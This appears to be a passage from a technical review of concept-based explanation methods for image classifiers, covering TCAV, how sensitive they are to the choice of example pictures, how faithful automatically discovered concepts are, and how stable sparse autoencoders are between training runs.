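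The tabular datasets allow a fairer comparison, because there $h(x) = x$ and the denominators are the same. The self-explaining network had no learned concepts on these datasets, so its advantage is evidence for the penalty rather than for concepts. This also fits the earlier finding that changing how a network is trained can make its explanations more stable without changing the units they use.

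A concept encoder is a neural network that takes pixels as input, so an invisible change to the image can alter the concept values. If the concept values change by at most $K$ per unit of change in the pixels, and the weights change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the concept values, then the weights change by at most $KL$ per unit of change in the pixels. The penalty is meant to keep $L$ small, but it does not limit $K$.

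### Concepts as directions inside a network

Other methods leave an existing network as it is and look for concepts in its internal layers. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe the usual procedure. To find a concept activation vector for stripes, researchers collect pictures with and without stripes, record one layer's activations for each picture, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector $v$ is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures. If $a$ stands for the activations of a new image, the network's sensitivity to stripes is

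$$\nabla_a S_c \cdot v$$

A widely used test called TCAV reports the share of images for which this number is positive.

A concept keeps its meaning wherever it appears in a picture, so researchers can average its scores over many images. A concept also does not need a location. In one test, Pahde and colleagues brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one class. Overall brightness does not belong to any one part of an image, but it can still have a direction in the network's activations.

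The drawback is that researchers can test only the concepts they have thought of and collected pictures for, so they would not test for a watermark that nobody suspected.

The direction can also be wrong. Suppose stripes raise the activation of one neuron by 1, while the lighting adds the same random amount to that neuron and to a second one. The best linear classifier subtracts the second neuron from the first to cancel out the lighting, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0). If the class score rises by 1 per unit of the first neuron and by 1.5 per unit of the second, stripes raise the score by 1, but the classifier's direction gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

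Pahde and colleagues recommend using the difference between the average activations of the two sets instead, which gives (1, 0) in this example. They planted known concepts in three datasets and trained a VGG16 network on each. In every convolutional layer, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the linear classifier was better at separating the images. They computed the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept, which gives the difference of averages some built-in advantage.

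### The choice of example pictures

Many directions can separate the same two sets of pictures, just as several two-pixel models could fit the same data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from the Pascal dataset. The vectors recognised their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of less than 0.09.

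Ramaswamy and colleagues also labelled 123 neurons with the concept that activated each most strongly, and 60 of them got very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The researchers recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

They also question whether networks use these concepts to recognise scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" lists toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The median learnability score, where higher means easier to learn, was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured how well simple classifiers could learn the concepts from another network's features rather than what the scene network does.

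People also struggle with long lists of concepts. In a study, 125 participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a picture when there were 8 to look for, but only 57 per cent when there were 32. They correctly predicted the network's output 65 per cent of the time with 8-concept explanations, compared with 60 per cent with example images.

Small changes to the example pictures can change the result. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered each value in a picture by at most 8 brightness steps to move the picture's activations towards those of unrelated pictures or of another concept. This made scales look unimportant for recognising snakes, and made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs. Random noise in the example pictures also changed the scores.

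The deliberate attack requires access to the example pictures, so it mainly threatens people who download them from a public collection. Random noise is more worrying because it needs no attacker. In both cases, the weak point is the example pictures rather than the image being explained, and altering a few of them can affect the explanation of every image.

### Concepts found automatically

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reviews several methods that discover concepts without labelled examples. ACE cuts pictures into segments and groups those that produce similar activations. CRAFT splits the activations into non-negative parts. CDISCO uses the main directions in which the activations vary. HU-MCD uses a separate segmentation model and can represent a concept as a space of several dimensions instead of a single direction. A sparse autoencoder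 learns a large set of directions and describes each image with only a few of them.

Each method gives every concept an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja test whether a simple weighted sum of the concepts reproduces the network's class scores:

$$\hat{S}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{c,k}$ its importance for class $c$. They convert both sets of scores to probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about 100 classes. The rank correlation compares the order of the classes. The last row comes from a separate test on the same network.

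| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods they tested is faithful. By probability error, CRAFT was about as bad as random concepts. This seems too harsh on CRAFT, because its weighted sum still picked the right class for nine images in ten. If all the class scores are too small, the probabilities are wrong even when the classes are in the right order. CRAFT's importances also come from a sensitivity analysis, so they were probably not meant as weights in a sum. But the rank correlation, which ignores scale, was low for every method.

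One likely cause is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, but then have to apply them to images of all the other classes. With more than five concepts per class, only HU-MCD and its predecessor, MCD, improved steadily, and both include a remainder that a user cannot interpret. The test also covers only the network's last layer, where a weighted sum is a natural summary.

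Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, in *FaCT*, respond to the same problem by building the concepts into the model, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did.

Scoring concepts one at a time also hides joint effects, as it does with pixels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, point out that a sensitivity score does not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" was enough on its own to keep the prediction.

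This approach would also distinguish the two 100-pixel detectors that have identical SHAP maps. The search is infeasible for 50,176 pixels, but 20 concepts have only about a million possible sets. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work further by assuming that restoring a concept never changes a prediction from the original class to another.

Removing a concept has the same weakness as blacking out pixels, however, because it can leave activations unlike any that the network normally produces.

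### Whether the same concepts come back

Sparse autoencoders were the most faithful of the methods in Kumar and Ahuja's table, and they can find very specific concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) applied them to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found a direction that responds to barbers but not to their clients.

But a second autoencoder trained on the same activations can find a different set of concepts. Fel and colleagues trained each type four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from different runs as closely as possible and averaged their cosine similarity. The table also shows how much of the variation in DINOv2's activations each method reproduced.

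| Method | Agreement between runs | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, fixed number of active concepts (TopK) | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, penalty on activity | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a figure of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts return and half are new, but the same average could arise if most of the directions moved a moderate amount. Pixel gradients do not have this problem. They vary between separately trained networks, but the gradient for one network and one image is the same every time.

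The proposed remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each direction to be close to a weighted average of typical activations found by clustering. It appears to combine the agreement of the older method with the accuracy of the newer ones.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute this. They point out that every archetypal run starts from the same cluster centres, so the sets of directions are identical before training begins. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 activations and measured the distance between runs, where 0 means identical directions:

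| Autoencoder | Starting directions | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | same cluster centres | 0.243 |
| Ordinary | same cluster centres | 0.068 |

With the same starting point, ordinary autoencoders agreed more closely than archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal runs from different points, but only on a language model. These runs moved closer together more slowly than ordinary ones, and after the same amount of training they were about twice as far apart.

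The vision test used only pictures of rabbits and one group of settings, so the archetypal method may do better elsewhere. The objection to the original comparison still holds, because runs that start with the same directions can agree at the end for that reason alone, not because of the data. A user who wants to know which concepts belong to the network can train several autoencoders from different starting points and keep the directions that recur. This takes several times as much computation, and a direction that recurs every time can still have little effect on the prediction.
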